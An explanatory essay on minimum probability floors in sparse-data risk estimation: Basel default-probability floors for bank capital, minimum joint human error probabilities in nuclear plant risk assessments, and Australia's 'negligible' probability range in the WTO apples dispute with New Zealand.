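Real defaults are heavily clustered in time. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) reproduces figures from the rating agency Moody's for borrowers with investment-grade ratings, the safer half of its scale. From 1990 to 2010 there were 54 defaults in 53,630 borrower-years, a rate of 0.1 per cent. Eleven of the 21 years had none, and 39 of the defaults came in 2002, 2008 and 2009.

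There were no defaults in the 11,876 borrower-years from 1992 to 1997. An analyst who applied the rule of three to this record would have been 95 per cent confident that the default probability was at most 0.025 per cent, a quarter of the 0.1 per cent average over the whole period. Either Basel floor would have raised that estimate, but not as high as the average.

Tasche wanted to avoid choosing a confidence level, so he started with a prior distribution for the default probability, updated it with Bayes' theorem and used the mean of the result as the estimate. If the prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and *k* of *n* independent borrowers default, the estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's add-one formula. With no defaults, the estimate falls to 0.05 per cent after about 2,000 borrower-years, a third of the number that the 95 per cent bound requires.

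He also found a prior that connects the two approaches. If the prior density is proportional to 1/(1 − *p*), which gives more weight to high default probabilities, the upper confidence bounds for independent defaults are exactly the percentiles of the updated distribution. The mean of that distribution is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). For one default among 1,000 borrowers, both priors give an estimate of 0.20 per cent, which lies between the 50 and 75 per cent upper confidence bounds.

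The choice of prior matters much more when defaults are correlated. At a correlation of 24 per cent, one default among 1,000 borrowers in a single year gives an estimate of 2.7 per cent if the prior covers every default probability from 0 to 100 per cent. The estimate falls to 2.3 per cent if the prior stops at 10 per cent, as Tasche recommends, and to 0.5 per cent if it stops at 1 per cent. The method removes the need to choose a confidence level, but with data this weak, the result depends heavily on which default probabilities the analyst considered possible.

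### Where estimates break down

None of these methods explains why the floor should be 0.05 per cent. In November 2025, the EU's European Banking Authority (EBA) published a staff paper on the question, *A Rationale of the PD Floor Under the IRB Framework*, which does not represent the agency's own position. In it, Casellina, Landini and Uberti (2025) found that the Basel Committee had given a general reason for the floor, the difficulty of estimating rare defaults, but had not clearly indicated how it arrived at the number.

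They asked how low a default probability can be before a bank can no longer correct for the errors in its estimate. The bank in their model has *N* borrowers and *T* years of data, and it uses the average observed default rate as its estimate of the default probability. It puts this estimate into the Basel formula to calculate *q*, the default rate that should be exceeded in only one year in a thousand. Even if the estimate is right on average, it is sometimes too low, and next year's default rate then exceeds *q* more often than intended.

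To correct for this, the bank adds a safety margin to its estimate before using the formula. The margin is a multiple of the estimate's standard error, and the multiple depends on a confidence level β. Casellina and colleagues simulated many portfolios to find the β that brings the frequency of such excesses back to 0.1 per cent. With 1,000 borrowers, 15 years of data and a correlation of 24 per cent, the required β is 79 per cent for a default probability of 1 per cent, and 87 per cent for one of 0.25 per cent.

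As the default probability falls further, β approaches 100 per cent and the correction stops working. With ten years of data, the lowest correctable probability for 1,000 borrowers is 0.25 per cent. At the Basel floor of 0.05 per cent, the default rate exceeds *q* in 2 per cent of cases, twenty times the target. Casellina and colleagues propose using the lowest correctable probability as the floor, and calculate it for portfolios of different sizes.

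| Correlation | Years of data | 250 borrowers | 1,000 borrowers | 1,500 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 7 | 1.2% | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| 24% | 15 | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| 24% | 20 | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.075% |
| 12% | 7 | 0.75% | 0.2% | 0.175% |
| 12% | 15 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 12% | 20 | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.04% |

Casellina and colleagues conclude that the Basel floor appears adequate for portfolios of at least 1,000 borrowers with more than 15 years of data, and that smaller portfolios could justify a higher one. But their results reach 0.05 per cent only at a correlation of 12 per cent. The Basel formula assigns a correlation of nearly 24 per cent to large companies with a default probability of 0.05 per cent, and at that level even 1,500 borrowers and 20 years of data give a floor of 0.075 per cent. With 1,000 borrowers and 15 years, the floor is 0.15 per cent, which would almost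 double the risk weight in the earlier example, from 17.5 to 33 per cent. A bank that estimates each grade separately would need that many borrowers in a single grade.

On these figures, the Basel floor therefore appears too low for large companies if it should be set at the lowest correctable probability. That may not be the right level, because a bank that has seen no defaults estimates a default probability of zero with a standard error of zero, so its safety margin is zero whatever the value of β. Its calculated *q* is then also zero, and a single default the following year would push the default rate above it.

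These banks account for nearly all the failures at the Basel floor. In the model, a portfolio of 1,000 borrowers with a true default probability of 0.05 per cent and a correlation of 24 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of going ten years without a default and a 21 per cent chance of at least one default in the next year. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the reported 2 per cent.

Any of the methods described earlier would give a bank with no recorded defaults a positive estimate. Even an estimate of 0.01 per cent would raise its *q* to 0.57 per cent, enough for five defaults among 1,000 borrowers. The chance of defaults exceeding *q* the following year would then be under 2 per cent instead of 21 per cent. The simulations show that banks should not use zero, but the level at which the simple average fails is not necessarily the right floor. Casellina and colleagues say they aim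 to justify a floor and leave its calibration to later work. They also assume the correlation is known, although estimating it would add error.

The formula may also allow for some of this error already. The Basel Committee set the confidence level as high as 99.9 per cent partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates, and it separately requires banks to add a margin of caution that grows with the likely error. A floor is a third protection against the same errors.

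### Borrowers that may be safer than the floor

The main evidence that some borrowers are safer than these floors imply comes from the banking industry. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for derivatives markets, objected to a different Basel floor, set at 3 basis points (0.03 per cent). It applies when banks use internal models to calculate capital against defaults on the securities they trade, including government bonds. ISDA's *FRTB IMA DRC and the 3 Basis Point Floor* (2022), based on analysis by the consulting firm Deloitte, estimates that governments with the top rating, AAA, have an average default probability of about 0.6 basis points.

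The rating agency S&P recorded no defaults in 929 country-years with an AAA rating between 1990 and 2021. Under the rule of three, that record alone supports an upper bound of 32 basis points on the annual default probability, more than ten times the floor. S&P's 3,688 company-years with an AAA rating since 1981, also without a default, support a bound of 8 basis points.

ISDA reaches a much lower figure by assuming that each grade is safer than the one below it and that governments are safer than companies with the same rating. As in most prudent estimation, the records of lower grades then help limit the estimate for the top grade. But ISDA also assumes, before seeing any data, that every combination of default probabilities that fits the ranking is equally likely, which favours low values for the top grade. With 21 ranked grades and no data, the average default probability for the best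 grade would be 1/22, or 4.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were only one grade. Adding more grades would lower the best grade's average further.

The estimate is fairly stable within this model. It stays below 1 basis point for correlations up to 50 per cent, and one additional default by an AAA government would not raise it above 1.5 basis points. Russia started 2022 with a BBB rating and defaulted that year, but including its default would have had a negligible effect.

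ISDA also reports that the 99th percentile of the estimated distribution is just under 3 basis points, and concludes that the floor is arbitrary and highly conservative. A supervisor could use the same result to defend 3 basis points as a cautious upper bound. The average of 0.6 basis points is the relevant figure for the expected loss on one bond, but the upper end of the distribution matters more for a large portfolio in a very bad year, because an error in the estimate affects every bond at once.

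None of this shows that the loan floor of 5 basis points is too high for companies. Covered bonds, which are backed by both the issuer and a pool of assets, had never defaulted, but ISDA made no estimate for them because there was too little data.

Clipping also weakens a bank's incentive to identify the safest companies, because it removes differences in default probability below the floor. A company with a default probability of 0.05 per cent may be a more profitable customer than one at 0.01 per cent if it pays a slightly higher interest rate. Without the floor, the loan to the safer company would need 62 per cent less capital.

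The strength of this objection depends on whether banks can tell such companies apart. With 10,000 borrower-years of data for each group, a bank would expect one default at 0.01 per cent and five at 0.05 per cent, and clustering of defaults could easily hide the difference. Casellina and colleagues suggest that their results also support rules against overly fine rating scales. A bank may still be able to rank companies by their debts and profits when it cannot measure their default probabilities, but the floor gives it no capital benefit for doing so.

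### Why governments are exempt

The loan floor does not apply to exposures in the sovereign class, or to the part of any other loan that a government guarantees. If a government guarantees 80 per cent of a company's loan, the floor applies only to the other 20 per cent. The Basel Committee's rule does not include a reason for the exemption.

ISDA offers some possible reasons in its case against the default-probability floor for trading. Governments can raise taxes and can often print the currency they borrow in. Banks also hold government bonds as a reserve they can sell quickly. Higher capital requirements could discourage banks from trading these bonds and raise governments' borrowing costs.

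These arguments concern the effects of a floor or the reasons governments should be safe, and do not solve the estimation problem. There are far fewer governments than companies, so their default probabilities are harder to measure. If scarce data were the only consideration, governments would need a floor more than companies do. The S&P data also include 57 government defaults, all by countries rated below investment grade at the start of the year.

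The exemption also exposes a flaw in the capital formula. For a loan of two and a half years, the maturity adjustment grows without limit as the default probability falls towards about 0.0003 per cent, and below that level it makes the capital requirement negative. The Basel Committee tells banks to treat a negative requirement on a sovereign exposure as zero.

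## Operator error in nuclear plants: the minimum joint error probability

Nuclear safety analysts have even less failure data than banks do. Accidents that require a long series of operator actions are so rare that no plant has a useful record of how often its crew would fail at them. Analysts therefore estimate the probability of each error from a model and multiply the results. The products can be so small that many analysts do not believe them, and some set a floor, called a minimum joint error probability, on the probability of the whole combination of errors.

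### From single failures to core damage

A probabilistic risk assessment is a model of the ways an accident could start at a plant and of the failures that would then let it damage the reactor core. A combination of failures that is enough to cause core damage is a cut set. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years, a backup pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and the operators fail to start another pump one time in a thousand. If these three failures together would damage the core, the frequency of the cut set is

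0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million years. The sum over all the cut sets is approximately the plant's core damage frequency.

Now suppose the operators have three separate chances to prevent the damage, and a one-in-a-thousand probability of missing each. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one-in-a-billion probability that they miss all three. The cut set's frequency falls to once in a trillion years, about seventy times the age of the universe.

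Multiplying the probabilities of individual errors is valid only if the errors are independent, and the same people usually make all of them. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), written for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists five links through which one error can make the next more likely. The two actions may involve the same systems, place, people or procedures, or happen close together in time.

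A shared cause can matter a great deal even when each error is rare. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, treat the first error as evidence about the conditions that the crew will face in the second. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a procedure is confusing. A crew makes each of two errors with probability 5 per cent if it is, and 0.05 per cent if it is not. Each error then has an overall probability of about one in a thousand, so an analyst who assumed independence would put the chance of both at one in a million. The true figure is

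0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² = 0.000025,

which is 25 times higher. Once the crew has made the first error, the chance that the procedure is confusing has risen from 1 to 50 per cent.

Most US analysts use a simpler set of rules from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). They judge how strongly each error depends on the one before, then assign the later error a probability of about 0.5 for high dependence, 0.15 for moderate and 0.05 for low. In the example with three chances, low dependence gives 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400,000, and high dependence gives one in 4,000. With no dependence it is still one in a billion, so the judgement about dependence alone can change the answer by a factor of 250,000.

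### The regulator's one in 100,000

These rules cover only the links that an analyst has thought of. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005), a report for the NRC usually known as NUREG-1792, sets a floor to account for the rest. The report asks analysts to keep the combined probability of all the operator errors in a cut set above "a justified value", and suggests about one in 100,000 (passage reproduced in EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events*, 2010). The reason given is that analysts can rarely rule out other shared causes, "random events such as even a heart attack".

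EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a non-profit research organisation for the power industry. Its report describes the floor as a response to completeness uncertainty, which is uncertainty about causes of failure that the risk model does not contain. If some unmodelled event would disable the whole response with probability *c*, and the three errors have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that the operators fail is approximately

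*c* + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

If *c* is one in 100,000 and the product is one in a billion, the unmodelled event accounts for 99.99 per cent of the total, so better estimates of the three errors would hardly change the total. Ord and colleagues' equation for flawed safety arguments has the same structure, and in both cases the largest term has the least evidence behind it.

Incident records give some support to the worry that risk models omit some causes of failure. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 35 operating events at nuclear plants, most of which involved 6 to 12 failures that were insignificant individually. Many of the failures came from poor maintenance, inadequate procedures or known faults that nobody had corrected. A typical risk model assumes an experienced crew, correct procedures and training that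 resembles the real accident. This evidence supports adding some probability for unknown causes, but it does not determine how much.

### How EPRI chose its values

The 2010 report proposed several floors to suit different situations. Some apply to a single operator error and others to a combination.

| Situation | Floor | EPRI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple action, little time or possible distraction | 1 in 10,000 | Somewhat below a typical hardware failure probability |
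| Simple, well-practised action, plenty of time | 1 in 100,000 | Between the values above and below |
| Simple, well-practised action, very long time, many indications | 1 in 1,000,000 | Failure is almost inconceivable |
| One function with several ways to succeed, very low dependence | 1 in 100,000 | Same as for a simple action in good conditions |
| Several errors, low dependence | 1 in 100,000 | Same as for one complex function with very low dependence |
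| Several errors, very low dependence | 1 in 1,000,000 | The combination is very unlikely |

The comparison with hardware justifies the floor only on grounds of convenience and is not evidence of how often operators actually fail. If the floor for an operator error is a little below the failure probability of the equipment, the error stays in the model, where an analyst will notice it if other conditions change, but does not outweigh the equipment failures.

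The value for several errors with low dependence has an even weaker basis. EPRI first chose a value for a simple action in good conditions because it lay between two other values. It took the value for a complex function from that one, and then took the value for several errors from the value for a complex function. EPRI acknowledged that nobody can derive these numbers from a model, because the causes are unknown, and that they rest on assumptions and expert judgement.

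The category boundaries determine which floor applies. Dependence counts as very low only if the actions are well separated in time, the procedures are clear, an independent crew member is watching for the need to act, and an alarm sounds. Without the alarm, dependence is low and the floor is ten times higher. EPRI treats errors as independent and applies no floor if they concern different safety functions, are separated in time and have a successful action between them. EPRI argues that the success shows the crew once again understands the situation. NUREG-1792, read strictly, would apply the floor even then.

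EPRI also used its lowest value to lower calculated probabilities that seemed too high. In some accidents at boiling-water reactors, operators have tens of hours to start cooling the suppression pool, a large body of water that absorbs heat from the reactor. The usual methods give a failure probability of about one in 100,000. Since the equipment is also very reliable, operator error can appear to be a major source of risk, even though the task is simple, familiar and almost impossible to forget. For such cases, EPRI allowed analysts to use one in a million or to argue in writing that the probability is negligible.

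Its informal survey of US utilities found little agreement. Six companies replied, one of them separately for two plants.

| Utility | Floor for one error | Floor for a combination |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 in practice | None |
| B | None | None, but extra checks below 1 in 100 million |
| C | None | None |
| D, first plant | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million within 24 hours, 1 in 2 million after |
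| D, second plant | None specified | 1 in 100,000 below 12 hours, 1 in 1 million near 12 hours |
| E | None | 1 in 1 million below 15 hours, 1 in 2 million above |
| F | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1 million |

Floors for single errors rarely had any effect. Utility F reported on 253 operator errors at four plants, and the floor had replaced the calculated value for only three of them. Most methods do not produce very low probabilities for a single error. The main exceptions are methods that relate the probability of failure to the time available, which can give very low values when the crew has much more time than it needs. Floors for combinations of errors mattered more, because multiplying the probabilities of the individual errors produces very small numbers.

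### A residual term and a death rate

MERMOS, a French method, uses a residual term where EPRI uses clipping. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the failure scenarios the team can identify, then adds a residual probability for scenarios nobody has imagined. In practice this residual is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. It has no more evidence behind it than EPRI's values do. EPRI reviewed MERMOS and several other methods and concluded that none of their limits had an objective basis.

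One floor does start from a measured quantity. Guidance from 2011 for SPAR-H, a method the NRC published in 2005, recommends a lower bound of one in 100,000 for an operator error. *Statistical evidence of minimum human error probability for an emergency event*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues, traces this bound to the cardiac death rate for men in their forties and fifties. The bound's designers put that rate at one in a million per hour, which gives one in 100,000 over ten hours.

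The calculation has several problems. A death rate of one in a million per hour is nearly 0.9 per cent a year, which seems high for men of that age. The probability of dying during a half-hour task would be only one in two million. Kim and colleagues also point out that operators work in crews, so one operator's death need not prevent the others from acting, although it would distract them.

The bound's other source was the floor in NUREG-1792. That floor was for combinations of errors, but SPAR-H's guidance and Utility F applied the same number to a single error. A single error should usually be more probable than a combination that includes it, so a reasonable minimum for a combination may be too low for one error.

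### Two mistakes in 107 simulated emergencies

Kim and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute tried to replace these judgements with data in a study presented at the PSAM 16 conference on probabilistic safety assessment in 2022. They used recordings of licensed crews in full-scale control-room simulators from 2017 to 2019, covering 107 runs of 12 emergency scenarios and 2,362 minutes in all.

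The researchers looked for a kind of error that most methods leave out, in which an operator following a procedure also operates equipment that the procedure does not mention. Crews did this occasionally, often out of habits formed in training, and it was usually harmless. It affected the plant's safety functions twice, when one crew wrongly stopped a pump injecting emergency cooling water and another wrongly opened a release valve connected to a damaged steam generator.

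Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the rate of harmful actions could depend on the crew's inexperience and on whether the scenario involved conflicting goals. The model's ordinary rate was 0.00044 per minute, and the rate was 26 times higher when an inexperienced crew faced conflicting goals.

They then allowed for the chance that someone would correct the mistake. One of the two crews had recovered, so they gave a 0.5 probability that the operator and colleagues would miss it. They used THERP's value of 0.05 for the chance that the shift's technical adviser would also miss it, and 0.034 for the chance that the next shift would. For a task that takes 30 minutes, the result is

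0.00044 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.034 × 30 = 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000, very close to the number that NUREG-1792 had suggested. A task of 60 minutes gives twice as much, and a new and difficult 30-minute task gives about 3 in 10,000.

The agreement holds only if the crew has more than eight hours to correct the mistake, because the calculation includes the check by the next shift. With between 30 minutes and eight hours, the same method gives 3.3 in 10,000, which is 33 times the suggested floor. For tasks with a very long time available, EPRI's floor is one in a million, about a tenth of the study's estimate. The data do not support one in 100,000 as a general minimum.

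Two events can hardly determine the minimum precisely. The model's two rates match one harmful action in about 2,270 minutes of ordinary operation and one in the remaining 90 or so minutes, when an inexperienced crew faced conflicting goals. With one event, a standard 95 per cent interval for the ordinary rate runs from about a fortieth of the estimate to five and a half times it. Even if every other factor were exact, the minimum could be anywhere from one in 3.5 million to one in 16,000.

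Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the simulator data were too sparse for a convincing conclusion and that they had chosen the explanatory factors by judgement. They had little data on recoveries, and THERP's rules have no empirical basis. They also assumed that a harmful unprescribed action leads directly to failure of the crew's assigned task, which may not be true. Their method could give better answers with many more simulator hours, but it would still measure only one of the causes that a floor is meant to cover.

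### What happened when analysts used the floor

EPRI thought that NUREG-1792 may have intended its figure as a prompt for analysts who calculated a lower value to check for an overlooked link between the errors. But many people read it as an absolute limit and raised lower values to one in 100,000 whether or not they had found anything wrong.

The floor caused trouble in the NRC's inspections. When inspectors find a problem at a plant, the agency estimates how much risk it created and gives it a colour, from green for very low significance through white and yellow to red. Problems during a shutdown often depend heavily on what the operators do next, since many automatic systems are off. If an analyst calculates a one-in-ten-million chance that the crew would have failed to respond, the floor raises it to one in 100,000, which multiplies the estimated risk by a hundred. EPRI reported that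 some findings that would otherwise have been green became white for this reason. The floor was as high as some of the thresholds that the estimates had to meet, so it could determine the result by itself.

Floors also hide differences between accidents. Suppose the first error has a probability of one in a thousand and each later error has low dependence on the one before. A crew with three chances to prevent core damage then fails with probability one in 400,000, and a crew with five chances fails with probability one in 160 million. A floor of one in 100,000 replaces both figures, so the two extra chances appear not to reduce the risk at all. Presley and colleagues warn that rankings distorted in this way can mislead the people who plan operator training.

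A floor can also distort the apparent value of equipment. Suppose a cut set contains an initiating event with a frequency of 0.1 per year, a pump with a failure probability of 0.01 and a combination of operator errors with a calculated probability of one in ten million. The floor raises the cut set's frequency from one in ten billion per year to one in 100 million per year. A pump that failed half as often would then seem to prevent 100 times as much risk as it would without the floor.

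EPRI contrasts this with a rupture of the reactor vessel, which most risk models treat as leading directly to core damage. The rupture term is the same before and after a change to the pump, so it cancels out when analysts calculate the effect of the change, just as equal residuals leave a ranking unchanged. The floor for operator errors does not cancel, because the model multiplies it by the failure probabilities of other equipment.

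Even when the floor correctly indicates that a risk is large, it doesn't show engineers what to fix. A plant can replace a gauge that the model shows operators are likely to misread, but when most of the risk comes from a number that stands for unknown causes, there is no particular procedure or training course to improve. EPRI expected this to be common at some European plants with many independent safety systems, where the other risks are already very small.

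Presley and colleagues also raise a question of consistency. A poor safety culture can lead to several equipment failures as easily as to several operator errors, but risk models do not usually include a floor for those failures. Such problems are instead addressed through inspections, performance monitoring and extra layers of protection. One could reply that the equipment models should have a floor too, but this would multiply the difficulties already described.

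Despite these harms, the floor does keep possible accidents in view. Risk assessment software discards cut sets below a cut-off frequency, so a wrong assumption of independence can remove an important accident before anyone reviews it. Presley and colleagues accept this concern as valid, particularly since the quality of dependence analysis varies widely between plants. But the floor also makes the software keep many more cut sets, and for some models the calculation takes far longer even when the total risk barely changes.

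### Counting one heart attack twice

The clearest technical error arises when several cut sets contain the floor. Presley and colleagues give an example with two cut sets that start with the same initiating event. The first requires operator errors 1, 2 and 3, and the second requires errors 1, 2 and 4. Both combinations have calculated probabilities below one in 100,000, so the analyst raises each to that value. If the frequency of the initiating event is *F*, the total is

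*F* × 0.00001 + *F* × 0.00001 = *F* × 0.00002.

Suppose the floor represents a single cause, a heart attack in the control room that would make the crew fail at all four actions. It has a probability of one in 100,000 and produces both combinations, so the correct total is *F* × 0.00001. The model counts the heart attack twice because it treats the two floors as separate events.

The error grows with the number of combinations. If a thousand combinations followed the same initiating event and contained only operator errors, floors of one in 100,000 each would add up to one in a hundred, even if a single cause with a probability of one in 100,000 accounted for all of them. Real cut sets usually include equipment failures, whose probabilities reduce the sum, but large models can contain thousands of combinations.

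The size of the error depends on what the floor represents. If each combination had its own unknown cause, with no overlap, adding the floors would be correct and the total would be 2 in 100,000. If half of each floor came from a shared cause and half from separate ones, the total would be 1.5 in 100,000. Presley and colleagues describe the floor as an unspecified mixture of shared and separate causes, so the exact amount of double counting is unknown.

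A similar problem arises when analysts divide one task into parts. Some models include a single error for failing to start emergency cooling, while others include one for not opening the right procedure and another for not carrying it out. Applying a floor to each of the two parts doubles the minimum for the same task. EPRI's 2010 report recommended setting one floor for the whole function and entering it in the model under a single name, so that the software would treat it as one event.

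Presley and colleagues went further and proposed removing the floor from the main model. Under their proposal, the analyst first decides using the best estimates, then repeats the calculation with a minimum of one in 100,000 or one in a million. If the result still meets the acceptance guidelines, no further work is needed. If it does not, the analyst identifies the accidents responsible and explains in writing, for each one, how the crew would learn of the problem, how much time they would have and who else could intervene. Decision-makers then judge whether the low estimate is credible or the plant needs another safeguard.

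This avoids distorting the rankings in the main model and returns the floor to roughly its original role as a prompt. The second calculation still contains double counting, which may make some plants do unnecessary work. The approach also relies on a written account to dismiss causes that its author may not have thought of. Presley and colleagues concede that neither minimum has a particular technical basis. Both have a history of use and happen to match common decision thresholds.

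### Naming the shared causes

*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes EPRI's newest method, in the version published in 2025, which is meant to reduce the unknown part. Older methods search the cut sets for combinations of errors and may find tens of thousands to assess. The new method starts with the plant's safety functions and groups the operator actions that serve each one. For each group, the analyst must describe a believable way that one failure of understanding could make all the actions fail, and assign a probability to that shared cause.

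The model then treats each operator error as having three possible sources: a cause specific to that action, the named cause shared by the group, and an event for unknown causes shared by almost every operator action in the model. This last event is the floor. Let *d* be the probability of the named cause, *u* that of the unknown ones, and *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ the probabilities of the specific causes. All three actions fail if either shared cause occurs or if all three specific causes do, so the joint probability is approximately

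*u* + *d* + *h*₁*h*₂*h*₃.

The floor has become a residual term. Because it is the same event everywhere, the software counts it only once when it appears in several cut sets. In the heart-attack example, unknown causes would contribute *F* × 0.00001, as they should. In the slides for the same work, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology*, Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues (2026) add that a single event removes clutter that can hide the real contributors to risk. The analyst still has to choose its value, and the 2024 edition of the US standard for risk assessments requires one.

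The analyst must also assign probabilities to the named causes. If the actions in a group have similar probabilities of a failure in understanding, within about a factor of ten, the analyst can use the lowest. Otherwise, the analyst works through a list of possible mechanisms, such as missed alarms, misleading instruments and skipped steps. If all of these are negligible, the method adds another, in which the crew concentrates on the wrong problem. Its probability is 5 in 100,000 if there is more than an hour to recover, and 5 in 10,000 if there is less.

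These two values come largely from the older judgements. Both start from the 2010 report's floor of one in 100,000 for several errors with low dependence, which EPRI had borrowed from its other categories. The new method multiplies that floor by five because the uncertainty is large. For short accidents it multiplies by a further ten, because analysts usually assume that extra staff and the emergency team reduce the chance of failure by a factor of ten, and they may not arrive within an hour.

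Thornsbury and colleagues give an example with seven actions that protect the seals of the reactor's main coolant pumps. The crew has at most 30 minutes for any of them. The probabilities of a failure in understanding range from 1.4 in 10,000 to 2.7 in 100, which is too wide a range for the simple rule. All the usual mechanisms are negligible, since several alarms would sound and no single step in a procedure affects every action. The result, 5 in 10,000, therefore comes entirely from the added mechanism. The simple rule would have given 1.4 in 10,000. Gunter and colleagues calculate that the older method could give between 4.65 in 10,000 and 1.7 in 100, depending on which errors occur together.

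In this example the standard value acts much like another floor, since the analyst uses it when the calculated probability is close to zero. But it refers to a specific kind of mistake, which can be compared with at least one real case. Thornsbury and colleagues mention an accident at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, where a fire distracted the crew from cooling the pump seals. A plant can respond to that kind of mistake by changing its training or procedures. If the floor for unknown causes were one in 100,000, the probability assigned to the named cause would also be fifty times the floor, so the floor's exact value would matter much less.

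Specialists reviewed the method in April 2026, according to Thornsbury and colleagues, or in March, according to the slides. The reviewers found no fundamental flaws but made 11 findings. They asked for fuller documentation of the method's technical basis, especially of how analysts identify the groups, and for more testing for earthquakes and other external hazards. Two utilities are trying the method in 2026, and reviews of the trials are planned for 2027.

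## Apples from New Zealand: what a "negligible" probability is worth in a trade dispute

Nuclear analysts set their probability floors deliberately, but Australia's quarantine agency, Biosecurity Australia, created something very like one when it defined "negligible" as a range from zero to one in a million. The range became part of a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Although the range included zero, the agency's model drew values from all of it, and the average draw was one in two million.

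Australia banned New Zealand apples in 1921 because of fire blight, a bacterial disease of apples, pears and related fruit. New Zealand applied for access in January 1999. Almost eight years later, Biosecurity Australia's *Final Import Risk Analysis Report for Apples from New Zealand* (2006) recommended letting the apples in under strict conditions, and the government agreed in March 2007. Inspectors would check orchards for fire blight four to seven weeks after flowering and disqualify any orchard with symptoms. Packing houses would also have to disinfect the fruit. Other conditions dealt with the fungal disease European canker and an insect called the apple leafcurling midge.

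New Zealand challenged the conditions at the WTO, under an agreement that requires measures against plant pests to be based on a scientific risk assessment. It won before a panel in August 2010 and on appeal that November.

### From words to numbers and back

The WTO's appeal report, *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010), describes how the agency rated risk. The agency estimated the annual probability that a pest would enter Australia, establish itself and spread, then translated that number into one of six terms. It also described the consequences in words, and used a grid to combine the two descriptions into a level of risk. Australia's stated policy was to reduce risk "to a very low level, but not to zero", so a risk rated "low" or higher required protective measures.

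The agency rated the consequences of fire blight as "high". The table shows what followed for each level of likelihood.

| Likelihood | Probability range | Risk if consequences are "high" | Measures required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.7 to 1 | High | Yes |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | High | Yes |
| Low | 0.05 to 0.3 | Moderate | Yes |
| Very low | 0.001 to 0.05 | Low | Yes |
| Extremely low | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Very low | No |
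| Negligible | 0 to 0.000001 | Negligible | No |

For fire blight, the action threshold was therefore an annual probability of one in a thousand. The agency's estimates fell in the "very low" range, just above that threshold, so it imposed conditions.

### The path of an apple

The agency estimated the annual probability by modeling the steps that take apples from the orchard to an Australian plant. It gave most steps a range of probabilities, and a computer repeatedly drew a value from each range and combined the values. Powell, who worked on risk assessment at the US Department of Agriculture, lists the ranges in *How to model a "negligible" probability under the World Trade Organization* (2013).

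The average of each range is enough to reproduce the first half of the calculation. About 2.7 per cent of apples carry the bacterium when picked, and contamination on the way to the packing house raises this to 4.0 per cent. Packing leaves only 55 per cent of those apples infested but contaminates 2.5 per cent of the clean ones, which brings the total to about 4.6 per cent. Five in six of these are still infested after transport, and the model includes no reduction from border inspection. The result is 3.9 per cent, the same as the agency's estimate.

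An infested apple does harm only if its bacteria reach a susceptible plant, which they cannot do by themselves. Biosecurity Australia thought the most likely carrier would be an insect that visited the flower end of a discarded apple and then an open flower. The plant would have to be in bloom, and the bacteria would have to survive on the rotting fruit. The agency called this step exposure and gave it a probability between zero and one in a million for each apple, with every value in the range equally likely. It then gave the disease a 70 to 100 per cent chance of establishing itself in orchards and nurseries, and the same chance of spreading from there.

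### Why the range worked as a floor

A uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely, gives very little weight to the smallest ones. Ninety per cent of draws between zero and one in a million are above one in ten million, and only 1 per cent are below one in 100 million. The average is 0.0000005, or one in two million. The agency could enter zero for a step it considered impossible, as it did for two steps in its analysis of the midge, but the smallest category for a possible event had this average however remote the agency thought the event was.

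Powell puts imports at a minimum of 50 million apples a year. At that volume, an event with an average probability of one in two million per apple would happen 25 times a year.

Ricardo Sgrillo, one of two risk-assessment specialists who advised the WTO panel, suggested a triangular distribution with its peak at zero. Its density falls in a straight line to nothing at one in a million, and its average is a third of the maximum. He also discussed a log-uniform distribution, which gives each power of ten the same weight, so a value between one in a billion and one in 100 million is as likely as one between one in ten million and one in a million. If the range runs from *a* to *b*, the average is

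(*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

| Distribution, with a maximum of one in a million | Average per apple | Events expected per year | Chance of at least one event in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from zero | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 25 | 98% |
| Triangular, peak at zero | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 | 96% |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 | 64% |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 | 20% |

The last column assumes that the true probability is unknown but the same for every apple. Under the widest log-uniform distribution, most draws are so small that 50 million apples would probably cause no events, but a few are large enough to cause dozens. The expected number is therefore about two, even though the chance of none is 80 per cent. For a disease that needs only one successful introduction, the chance of at least one event may matter more than the expected number.

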